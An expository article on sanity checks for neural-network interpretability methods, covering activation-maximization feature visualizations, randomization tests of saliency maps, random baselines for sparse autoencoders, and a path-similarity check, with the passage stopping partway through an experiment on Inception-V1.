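# Sanity checks for feature visualizations and what passing one establishes

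## Feature visualizations and the idea of a sanity check

A feature visualization is a synthetic image that strongly activates one part of a neural network. Researchers make these images to find out what that part detects. If the image for one part of an image classifier is full of feathers, they would naturally conclude that the part detects feathers. Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent introduced the technique in 2009, and it has become a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) mention its uses in debugging and neuroscience, and proposals to use it in outside audits of AI systems.

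All of these uses assume that the picture represents the network accurately. This is hard to confirm because, for most parts of a network, nobody knows in advance what the picture should show, and a misleading picture can still look meaningful. Researchers have therefore devised sanity checks. These are tests that a trustworthy explanation method should pass, though an untrustworthy one may pass them too.

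### Layers, units and activations

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a category, such as "feather" or "bell pepper". Most classifiers in this literature learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A classifier works through a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before it. In a convolutional network, long the usual design for images, the early layers learn edges and simple textures and later layers learn more complex patterns, as the textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes. The final layers turn the result into a classification.

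Each layer consists of units. The simplest unit, a single neuron, multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A channel is a unit that applies one small set of weights at every position in the image, so its output is a map of numbers. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) note in *DORA* that taking the average or maximum of such a map reduces it to a single number. A unit's output for a given image is its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels, and afterwards the weights stay fixed. A unit, together with everything before it in the network, is then a function f from images to numbers.

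The last layer has one unit per class. Training raises the "feather" unit's activation on photographs labeled "feather" and lowers it on the rest, so we know the unit's target without looking inside the network. Geirhos and colleagues chose the last layer for their own sanity check for this reason. A unit in an earlier, hidden layer has no label. Training shaped its weights only through their effect on the final answer, and it may not stand for any single concept. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which made the technique popular, shows a hidden unit in Google's GoogLeNet classifier (also called Inception-V1) that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies.

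Even when we know which class a last-layer unit is trained to detect, we may not know which image features activate it. Bykov and colleagues plotted the activations of the "Siberian husky" unit of a ResNet18 classifier over ImageNet's validation photographs. The photograph with the highest activation belonged to a different class, "dogsled", and the unit also activated strongly on images with snowy backgrounds. That looks like a spurious correlation, a link in the training data between a label and something incidental to it. An explanation that showed only a dog would match the unit's label but omit its response to snow.

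### Activation maximization

The usual way to make a feature visualization is activation maximization. It starts from an image of random noise. The network computes the chosen unit's activation for that image, and calculus supplies the gradient, which gives for every pixel how much the activation would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly. A program then shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, feeds the new image in, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. In the survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, each step takes this form:

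next x = x + ε · ∂f(x)/∂x

Here x is the image and ε is the step size. Training a network uses the same method to change the weights, but here the weights stay frozen and the image changes.

A feature visualization can maximize a whole channel, as Olah and colleagues mostly did, or a single neuron at one position. For a class, researchers usually maximize the raw score of the last-layer unit, before the softmax, which is the formula that turns all the class scores into probabilities adding up to one. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain this choice in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. The probability of "ladybug" can rise because the score for "ladybug" went up or because the scores for everything else went down, and only the former is informative about ladybugs.

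Without added constraints, the procedure produces images that people can't interpret. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on the "bell pepper" unit of a classifier called CaffeNet. The resulting image activated the unit strongly and the network classified it as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like coloured static. Such images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Olah and colleagues trace part of the problem to the layers that shrink the image as it passes through the network, because these layers create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They say they do not fully understand the rest.

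The remedy is an image prior, meaning any built-in preference for some images over others. The most direct kind subtracts a penalty from the activation, such as one on differences between neighbouring pixels. This removes static but also real edges. Two other priors became standard.

One is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the pixel grid loses its effect when the image moves by a pixel or two, so the search favours patterns that survive such changes. Written out, the aim is to find

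x* = arg max over x of E[ f(t(x)) ]

where t is a random transformation and E is the average over all the transformations that might come up. In words, x* is the image with the highest average activation under small random shifts, turns and changes of size. In practice the program draws a fresh transformation at each step and never computes the whole average. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps. At each one they padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 percent either way, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding.

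The other standard ingredient is a Fourier parameterization. Any image is a sum of waves, with slow waves for broad shapes and fast waves for fine detail. The program adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that broad shapes change more readily than they would pixel by pixel. It can still reach every image in principle. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether this only speeds up the search or also leads it to different final images, but it seemed to reduce the static when no other priors were used.

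*Probing the Probes* (2025) still uses this recipe with the default transformations. The recipe works less well on newer and deeper classifiers. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) found that the fine-grained noise comes back on these models however many transformations one adds.

### What the prior contributes to the picture

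The picture is unreadable without a prior, so it has to depend on both the network and the prior. The choice of settings can matter a good deal. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), a study of features inside an image generator, compared several strengths of random transformation. It reports that for most features the pictures differed only in quality, but for one feature, strong transformations turned a muddy picture resembling a crowd into a clear picture of something like cables. The cables agreed with the real images that activated the feature, but someone who had only the crowd picture would have had no reason to doubt it.

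Priors also lower the activation that the search reaches. When Fel and colleagues switched off the random transformations while visualizing classes of a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier, the average class score rose from 3.22 to 12.4. By their measures, the images also moved further from real photographs. The standard recipe therefore produces a compromise between maximizing a unit's activation and satisfying the priors.

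The worry is greatest for learned priors. These methods use a second network, trained to produce realistic images, and search only the images that network can generate. The results are by far the most lifelike, but a recognizable face may come from the second network rather than the one under study. Olah and colleagues cautioned in 2017 that it may be unclear which parts of such an image come from the network under study. Nguyen and colleagues, who had developed one of the best-known methods of this kind, repeated the warning in 2019, writing that "it is unclear whether a synthesized visual feature comes from the image prior", from the target network, or from both.

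Nguyen and colleagues also trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped, then visualized its units with a generator trained on normal photographs. The visualizations came out in the swapped colours, so the prior had evidently not overridden the network on colour. This is reassuring, but it tested only one generator, and the result may not carry over to shapes or whole objects. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) still thought the risk of the prior overriding the network serious enough to avoid learned priors altogether. They were visualizing a network that predicts brain activity, including activity in a region that responds to faces, and a face produced with a learned generator would have been weak evidence because the generator itself could have supplied it.

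Simpler priors have the same problem. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting a penalty is mathematically the same as assuming that some images are more probable than others. A smoothness penalty therefore yields smooth pictures whether or not the unit has anything to do with smoothness. But a hand-made prior can add less to the picture than a learned one. It can blur an edge, for example, but it can't supply a face.

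### Dataset examples and saliency maps

Another kind of explanation is the dataset example, a natural photograph of the kind the network was trained on that strongly activates a unit. Researchers find dataset examples by running a large collection of photographs through the network and keeping those that activate the unit most, often the top nine. Because these are real photographs, they have no artifacts from a method of generating images. But, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, photographs contain many things at once. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, it may be responding to the bird or to the branch. The collection may also lack the images needed to tell which, and the top nine may all show only one of several things that activate the unit.

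Dataset examples can show the whole range of a unit's activations, including weak ones, whereas optimization ordinarily gives a single extreme. Olah and colleagues used both methods on a hidden unit of GoogLeNet. The first visualization had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. They then added a term to the objective that pushed several visualizations to differ from one another. Some of the new ones had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

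A saliency map is a heatmap over one input that marks the regions said to have influenced the network's output. For the photograph of the bird, it might highlight the branch. It is meant to explain the network's response to that image alone, while a feature visualization is meant to describe a unit in general. Fel and colleagues describe the difference between the two methods as one of "where" against "what". A heatmap over the branch does not show whether the branch's colour, texture or shape influenced the output. Saliency maps matter here mainly because researchers developed sanity checks for them first.

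### What its proponents claimed

The strongest claim for feature visualization comes from Olah and colleagues, who wrote that optimization separates what causes a unit's behavior from "things that merely correlate with the causes". Birds and branches, for instance, appear together in photographs because birds sit on branches. Optimization starts from noise, where nothing links the two, so a branch should form only if branches raise the activation. Zhu and Cangelosi repeated the claim almost word for word in 2025.

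Nguyen and colleagues describe a network that writes captions for photographs. They searched for images that would make it produce "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got images of branches and trees with no birds. They then erased the bird from a real photograph, and the network still reported one. The visualizations had suggested that the network could report a bird without seeing one, but it took the edited photograph to confirm this.

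But the objective rewards whatever raises the activation and has no term that penalizes incidental content. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) make this objection in *VITAL*, using the example of a unit that detects part of an animal's face. Most animals in the training photographs stand on grass, so grass and faces become correlated inside the network too, and activation maximization does not discourage grass from appearing in the image. Olah and colleagues themselves placed the available priors on a scale, with stronger priors giving more realistic images but a greater risk of misleading correlations. By their account, the claim about causes therefore holds best for the images that are hardest to interpret. They supported the claim by comparing visualizations with dataset examples, which is suggestive, but they did not test it on units whose causes they already knew.

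The 2017 work presented feature visualization as one building block among several, cautioning that "by itself" it "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". A year later, Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* noted that the 2017 work had left out how the units connect to what the network does in practice.

### Convincing, faithful and useful images

People who call a visualization "good" may mean that it looks convincing, that it reflects what the network does, or that it helps a person predict what the network will do with a new image. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

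The bell-pepper static looks unconvincing, but it reflects something true about CaffeNet because the unit does respond to it. A face supplied by a generator can be convincing without reflecting anything true about the network. Fel and colleagues, whose method produces much more natural images than the 2017 recipe, state that realism does not imply an effective explanation. They add that a visualization may have to look unlike natural images to reveal a spurious feature. Zhou and colleagues (2026) also insist that interpretability is not visual realism, although they use closeness to natural images to measure what people can understand.

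"Reflecting the network" can also mean different things. For Zhou and colleagues, an image is faithful if it activates the unit strongly, which is a low bar. Bladon and Bent's search found an image with a predicted response of 0.339 in the face region, against 0.080 for a photograph of a face, but they warn against concluding that the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. Geirhos and colleagues set a stricter standard, that the network process the image in much the way it processes natural images.

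Only an experiment with people can show whether a visualization helps someone predict the network's behavior. In a typical experiment, participants see the visualizations for a unit and then choose which of two new images will activate it more. A visualization could be entirely faithful and still not help participants choose, because knowing what produces a unit's extreme activations may not help them compare ordinary photographs that produce intermediate ones.

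### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for something if the thing cannot occur without it, and sufficient if the condition alone guarantees the thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives oxygen as an example of a necessary condition, since there would be no human life without it. Oxygen is not sufficient for human life, because it can be present where there are no humans, as in a sealed tank.

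A sanity check tests a necessary condition. If a method fails, the evidence against it is as strong as the case for thinking the condition necessary. Passing removes one possible reason for distrust but leaves the others. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to an X-ray, which can show that something is wrong by revealing a fracture, but which does not guarantee a clean blood test when the image is clean.

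The most basic check on a feature visualization is whether it activates its unit. An image that does not is worthless as a picture of what the unit detects. The bell-pepper static passes this check easily, and a face whose features come from a generator might pass too. A false pass occurs when a misleading explanation passes a check. The two main checks in the literature are more demanding. Randomization tests scramble the network's weights or its training labels and check whether the explanation changes. The path-similarity check tests whether a visualization activates the earlier layers as natural images of the same class do. Both are meant to test whether the image reflects the network, and neither measures whether a person can use it to predict anything.

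## Randomization tests of whether an explanation depends on the trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed randomization tests based on the principle that an explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. An explanation that stays the same after randomization can't help much in finding out what training did or in finding faults in the network. They ran their tests on saliency maps, though they say the approach applies to any kind of explanation.

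"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses an edge detector to illustrate the danger of judging saliency maps by eye. An edge detector is a classical image-processing program that outlines the sharp transitions in a picture. It has no training data and doesn't depend on any network, yet its output for a photograph looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps for the same photograph. The outline of a bird seems a good explanation of the answer "bird" because many of the edges are on the bird.

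### The two tests

The weight test is easiest to follow in a model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient of f is (w₁, w₂), so an explanation based on the gradient must change when the weights do. This dependence is harder to see in a deep network, and Adebayo and colleagues measured it step by step. They computed the saliency map of a photograph with the trained network, gave the top layer new random weights, then computed the map again and compared the two. They continued down the network, randomizing one more layer each time, until no trained weights remained. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. They call this cascading randomization. They also randomized each layer separately, leaving the rest as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

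The label test randomizes the training labels rather than the weights. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the saliency maps of two networks of the same design, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a sandal might be labeled "coat". The second network was trained until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 percent of the training images. It could do this only by memorizing them, and it did no better than chance on new images. The paper points out that if an explanation of diagnoses from CT scans stayed the same after the diagnoses were assigned at random, it never explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

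They ran the weight test on Inception v3 and on small networks for two simpler datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing). The label test used only the small networks. These were the main methods:

| Method | How it makes the map | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly | Passed |
| SmoothGrad | Average of the gradient maps for several noisy copies of the image | Changed substantially in the label test |
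| Grad-CAM | Channels of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their influence on the class score | Passed |
| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel values | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients summed along a path from a blank image to the real one, multiplied by the difference between the two | Mixed |
| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, but with negative values zeroed on the way back through the network | Failed |
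| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Failed |

To compare two maps, they mainly used the Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by importance and measures how well the rankings agree. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They calculated it with and without the signs of the pixel scores. For ImageNet they added two measures of visual resemblance. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps, and the other compares the directions of their edges. To check that a score well above zero meant a real resemblance, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and every measure came out within 0.002 of zero.

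Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed no matter how many layers had their weights randomized. In a medical example, Adebayo and colleagues used a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. They made a Guided Backpropagation map for one X-ray with the trained weights and another with entirely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist who found the first reasonable would have found the one from the untrained network equally reasonable.

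For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. The outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values with the original maps stayed high. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, so its structure can remain visible in the maps even when the weights are random. The effect is especially strong on MNIST because the background pixels are zero, which makes the maps zero there whatever the weights are.

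Even the plain gradient, which passed, can outline objects when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network that applies a single 3 × 3 filter, sets negative outputs to zero and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby outputs are above zero. In a uniform area, this pattern is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is the same too. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map. Some of what a saliency map shows may therefore come from the network's architecture, which is the same before and after training.

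Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. It gives no evidence about whether the network relies on spurious correlations, because the network learns those too. If a classifier recognizes huskies partly by snow, randomizing its weights destroys its response to the snow as well as to the dog. The map would therefore change and pass the test whether it had highlighted only the dog or both the dog and the snow.

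### How a good method can fail

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the developers of Integrated Gradients, soon objected to the method's mixed result. They found that the method passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the pixel scores, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A score's sign indicates whether the pixel counts for or against the class, so a comparison that drops it ignores part of the explanation.

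In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) traced the failure to multiplying by the input. They compared Integrated Gradients on Inception with and without this step. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer onward, and their structural similarity to the original was about half as high as with it. They then ran the same test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. Both versions of Integrated Gradients passed, with a median similarity to the original explanation close to zero.

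The difference seems to come from how the two kinds of network represent their inputs. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers with no visible pattern. To get one score per word, Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up the scores for the numbers in its list, and positive and negative values largely cancelled. These comparisons used only about ten examples each, but they make it hard to say that Integrated Gradients fails the test in general, since the failures were on images, with the multiplier, and under certain measures.

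Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected more generally that even a perfect saliency method can fail the randomization test. The digit is the only thing in an MNIST image, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight it. A random network also responds mostly to the digit, so a correct map for that network would highlight it too, and the two maps would be similar. Most ImageNet photographs also have one main object near the centre, so the same problem may arise there.

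In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder: it affects both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld's remedy is to compare maps across several tasks. For an image x, they define the effect of training on the map as

Λ(x) = Σₜ ( S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ) · Pr(T = t | X = x)

where S(x; Mₜ) is the map for a network trained on task t, S(x; M′) is the map for a random network, and the last factor is the probability that an image like x belongs to task t. If the only task is ordinary digit recognition, this reduces to the original test. If the set includes a task on which a trained network has to look somewhere unusual, a method that depends on the weights has a chance to show it.

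They built several such tasks. In one, half the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to classify each digit as whole or not. For the same intact digit, the trained network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's. In another, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as a cup of espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. For a network trained on these pairs to about 77 percent accuracy, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted only the espresso, while for a random network both methods highlighted both pictures.

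This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model in general, but it gives less support for using the method in everyday practice. On ordinary photographs and on the bone X-ray, the map still looks much the same whether or not the network is trained, so a person who sees only the map learns little about the network. Yona and Greenfeld do not defend the method on those images. They mainly conclude that the test is less useful than it seemed. Both methods pass on the new tasks, so the test gives no reason to prefer either, and as a necessary condition it may be "too weak to provide meaningful distinctions".

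### Noise, and what survives the scrambling

Binder and colleagues began from a contradiction between the randomization test and an occlusion test, in which they blurred the regions that a map marked as most important, one after another, and recorded how quickly the class score fell. In the occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation substantially outperformed the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although the randomization test had ranked it below all three. They acknowledge that occlusion has its own weakness, because partly blurred photographs are unlike anything in the training data. But the reversal was large enough to need explaining, and they found two reasons for it.

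One is that noise scores very well. The structural similarity of two maps A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patterns of noise have a covariance of about zero, so the whole score is close to zero, which the randomization test counts as the best result. A program that ignored the network and returned fresh static every time would pass with top marks. This is a false pass of the plainest kind. It also casts doubt on the good scores of real methods, because gradients in deep networks are themselves noisy. Their maps may change so much partly because they contain so much noise.

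The other explanation is that randomizing from the top down leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized, which will make the two maps resemble each other.

Binder and colleagues also proved that large activations tend to keep their influence when the next layer is random. They considered two groups of activations, in which every member of one group is at least K times as large as any member of the other. The probability that the smaller activations contribute more to a unit with random weights is at most the probability that a draw from a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails) exceeds K. The width of the distribution depends on the sizes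 of the groups. For groups of equal size and K = 10, the bound is about 3 percent. So the parts of an image that produced strong activations in the trained lower layers will usually still dominate the map after randomization.

Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more because their skip connections copy activations past a layer and add them back afterwards. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. The network was still doing much the same thing, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

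They accept that an explanation should depend on the weights. They advise using the test only to check whether randomization has any effect, and never to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, and it means that a failure needs as much investigation as a pass. A map may stay the same because the method ignores the network, or because the network's behavior stayed the same on that image.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) keeps the test but proposes two new ways to measure the result. The first uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise. The second scrambles the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, so it needs no similarity score. The paper reports that both are more reliable than the original test. Neither clearly addresses Yona and Greenfeld's objection to the tasks.

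The original test is now routine, and the software package Quantus includes it. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) used the package to check a new saliency method. Most of the correlations between the original and randomized maps were between −0.2 and 0.3, which counts as a pass. But randomizing only the fourth layer gave a correlation of 0.92. Either the maps were insensitive to that layer or the network's output barely depended on it, and we can't tell which from the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) still lists sanity-check failures among the common problems of saliency methods.

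### What randomization would show for feature visualizations

Guided Backpropagation failed the randomization test because its map reproduced so much of the input photograph. Activation maximization has no input photograph to reproduce. It searches for an image that maximizes the unit's activation, written a(θ, x) by Nguyen and colleagues, which depends on both the weights θ and the image x. Changing the weights changes the function being maximized, so the search should produce a different image. Almost any feature visualization should therefore pass, including the bell-pepper image that looks like unreadable static.

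Randomizing a classifier layer by layer, starting from the last, might still be interesting. With only the last layer randomized, the "feather" unit would become a random mixture of the patterns in the layer below. Its visualization would presumably lose the feathers but keep some learned textures, which would disappear as earlier layers were randomized too.

Measuring the change would be awkward, though. Two runs of activation maximization on the same trained unit can start from different noise and put the same pattern in different places, so the images may have little in common pixel by pixel. A low similarity between the images before and after scrambling would therefore mean nothing without a baseline for how similar two runs on the unscrambled network are. Without it, a visualization method would pass because its images vary from run to run, as random static does.

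Randomization could be more informative for methods with a learned prior. A generator trained on photographs might produce a realistic picture even when the classifier is random. If people found these pictures as meaningful as those made with the trained classifier, the realism would evidently come from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with swapped colours had a similar purpose, but it changed what the classifier learned instead of removing it.

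Nobody appears to have published a randomization test of activation-maximization images. The closest work is *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016), which tried "deep visualization" with untrained networks. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) reports that it succeeded at reconstructing an image from a network's activations, generating textures, and transferring the style of one picture to another. Reconstruction involves searching for an image whose activations match those of a given photograph. Even random layers preserve enough of the photograph to recover it, so a recognizable reconstruction is no evidence of learning. This result doesn't transfer directly to activation maximization, which has no target activations from a real photograph to match.

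### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Random controls have recently become important for another object of explanation. Since a single hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things, many researchers no longer study units directly. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of a layer as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

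Here x is the list of activations in the layer, each dⱼ is a pattern, or feature, in the dictionary, and zⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards both reconstructing x accurately and keeping nearly all the zⱼ at zero for any one input. The dictionary is often 16 to 64 times as large as the layer. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept. They then explain features much as they explain units, by collecting the inputs that activate them most.

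Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied Adebayo and colleagues' idea to this procedure. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of them. In one version, they replaced every weight with noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept only the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) at the input. They also used Pythia's own weights from before training.

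To score the features, Heap and colleagues had a language model read passages that activated a feature and write a description of it. The language model then had to judge from the description which marked tokens would activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably lower, which fits an earlier finding by other researchers that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, and the scores fell almost to chance.

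The descriptions for the random models may have been correct. Many of those models' features responded to a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, and the autoencoder finds it. This resembles Yona and Greenfeld's point about MNIST that the random network has some real structure, which a correct explanation will reveal. The scores may have accurately measured how well a description predicted a feature's activity, but they did not show that training had produced the feature.

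Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and this did differ between trained and random models. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had an accurate description. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that high average scores are not enough to show that sparse autoencoders have found something learned, not that the autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

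### Random features in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model as trained and made part of the autoencoder random. In the "frozen decoder" version, the patterns dⱼ were fixed at random values, and training could adjust only the conditions under which each one became active. In the "frozen encoder" version, the directions that determine when a feature becomes active were fixed at random values, and training adjusted the patterns and the activation thresholds. In the "soft-frozen" version, training could adjust the patterns, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

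These are averages over three runs for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature detects a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing measures how well one fact, such as the country Paris is in, can be changed without disturbing others, such as the language people speak there.

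| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated scores for descriptions were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. But across 30 comparisons on two language models, full training was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for probing and in 20 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders is therefore too strong.

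The soft-frozen version, which does best, is less random than it sounds. A pattern with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of about 0.6 to an orthogonal direction chosen by training, which leaves plenty of room to learn something. The frozen decoder is a stricter baseline. It loses much of the reconstruction and a good part of the editing score, but its probing score hardly drops. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. On this evidence, probing with the best single feature is a particularly poor way to show that an autoencoder has learned anything.

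They also compared trained and random autoencoders on CLIP, a model trained on images and text, by looking at the ImageNet photographs that activated each feature. In two of the four layers, some trained features had clearer themes than the random ones. In the other two, many trained features were ambiguous, and the difference between trained and random features was not always sharp. Photographs that seem to share a theme are therefore weak evidence that the feature they activate was learned.

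Other recent comparisons have found clear differences between learned and random features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) examined autoencoders trained in the same way on a small language model and a randomly initialized copy. A measure of the dictionary's geometry was almost at its theoretical minimum for the random copy and above it for the trained model in all ten layers, though the comparison covered only one pair of models. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced a trained autoencoder's encoder with a random one of the same width. The learned features matched symbols better than the random ones, including symbols from libraries of formal mathematics. The random encoder was an imperfect control because 11 percent of its features never became active in the calibration sample, although its average number of active features was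 about the same.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports every dictionary stability score next to the score that random dictionaries would get. When computing power was limited, the reconstruction error alone could make training look finished because it appeared to have settled, while the similarity between dictionaries from different training runs was still within 1.5 percent of the similarity between random ones.

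## Comparing a network's response to visualizations and to photographs

Nearly any feature visualization should pass a randomization test. Geirhos and colleagues proposed a more demanding test, the path-similarity check, which compares a trained network's response to a visualization with its response to photographs. People look at the visualization of a "cat" unit to learn how the network recognizes cats in photographs. If the visualization is a good guide, the network should process it much as it processes a photograph of a cat.

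If some hidden units respond to paws and others to wings, two photographs of cats should activate many of the same hidden units, and a photograph of an airplane should activate different ones. The overlap between two cat photographs is never complete, and a cat photograph and an airplane photograph may also share some features, such as a blue sky. A good visualization of the "cat" unit should activate the units for paws. If it activates the "cat" unit through hidden units that hardly respond to photographs of cats, it may still reveal something true about the network, but not how the network recognizes cats.

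Geirhos and colleagues had already altered networks so that the visualizations were unrelated to the networks' behavior on photographs. They used the check to find out whether ordinary networks have a similar problem.

### How the check measures similarity

The check works layer by layer. For any image, the activations in a layer form a list of numbers. The Spearman correlation between the lists for two images is 1 if both rank the layer's activations in the same order, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Averaging over many pairs of images gives three numbers for each layer. S_same is the average for two photographs of the same class, S_diff is the average for two photographs of different classes, and S_vis is the average for a visualization and a photograph of the class it is supposed to depict. The score for the layer is

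(S_vis − S_diff) / (S_same − S_diff)

As an invented example, suppose that the correlation in some layer averages 0.40 for two photographs of cats, 0.20 for photographs of a cat and an airplane, and 0.22 for a cat visualization and a cat photograph. The score is then (0.22 − 0.20) / (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that the visualization resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 would mean that it resembles them no more than an airplane photograph does. At 0.1, it resembles them only slightly more than an airplane photograph does. The score can also be negative. If S_vis were 0.16, the score would be −0.2, because the visualization would correlate less with cat photographs than an airplane photograph does.

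The rescaling matters because the raw correlations are hard to interpret by themselves. In this example, the network's responses to two photographs of cats have a correlation of only 0.40, so a value of 0.22 is not as poor as it sounds.

Geirhos and colleagues explain why they use a correlation by treating a path as the set of units that leads from the image to the unit under study. If each unit on the path is assigned a 1 and every other unit a 0, the correlation between two paths in a given layer is 1 if they use the same units, 0 if they overlap only as much as expected by chance, and −1 if each uses exactly the units that the other leaves out. Real activations vary in degree, so the check uses the activations themselves. They chose Spearman's correlation over Pearson's because Pearson's measures how well a straight line fits the data, and they had no reason to care whether the relationship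 was linear.

### The experiment on Inception-V1

They ran the check on Inception-V1, using the standard 2017 method to visualize units in the last layer. A full comparison was impractical. The network has 138 layers and sublayers, and the largest has 802,816 activations for every image, so a single correlation takes about a third of a second. They estimated that comparing photographs of every class in ImageNet's validation set with those of every other class would take about 1,800 years.

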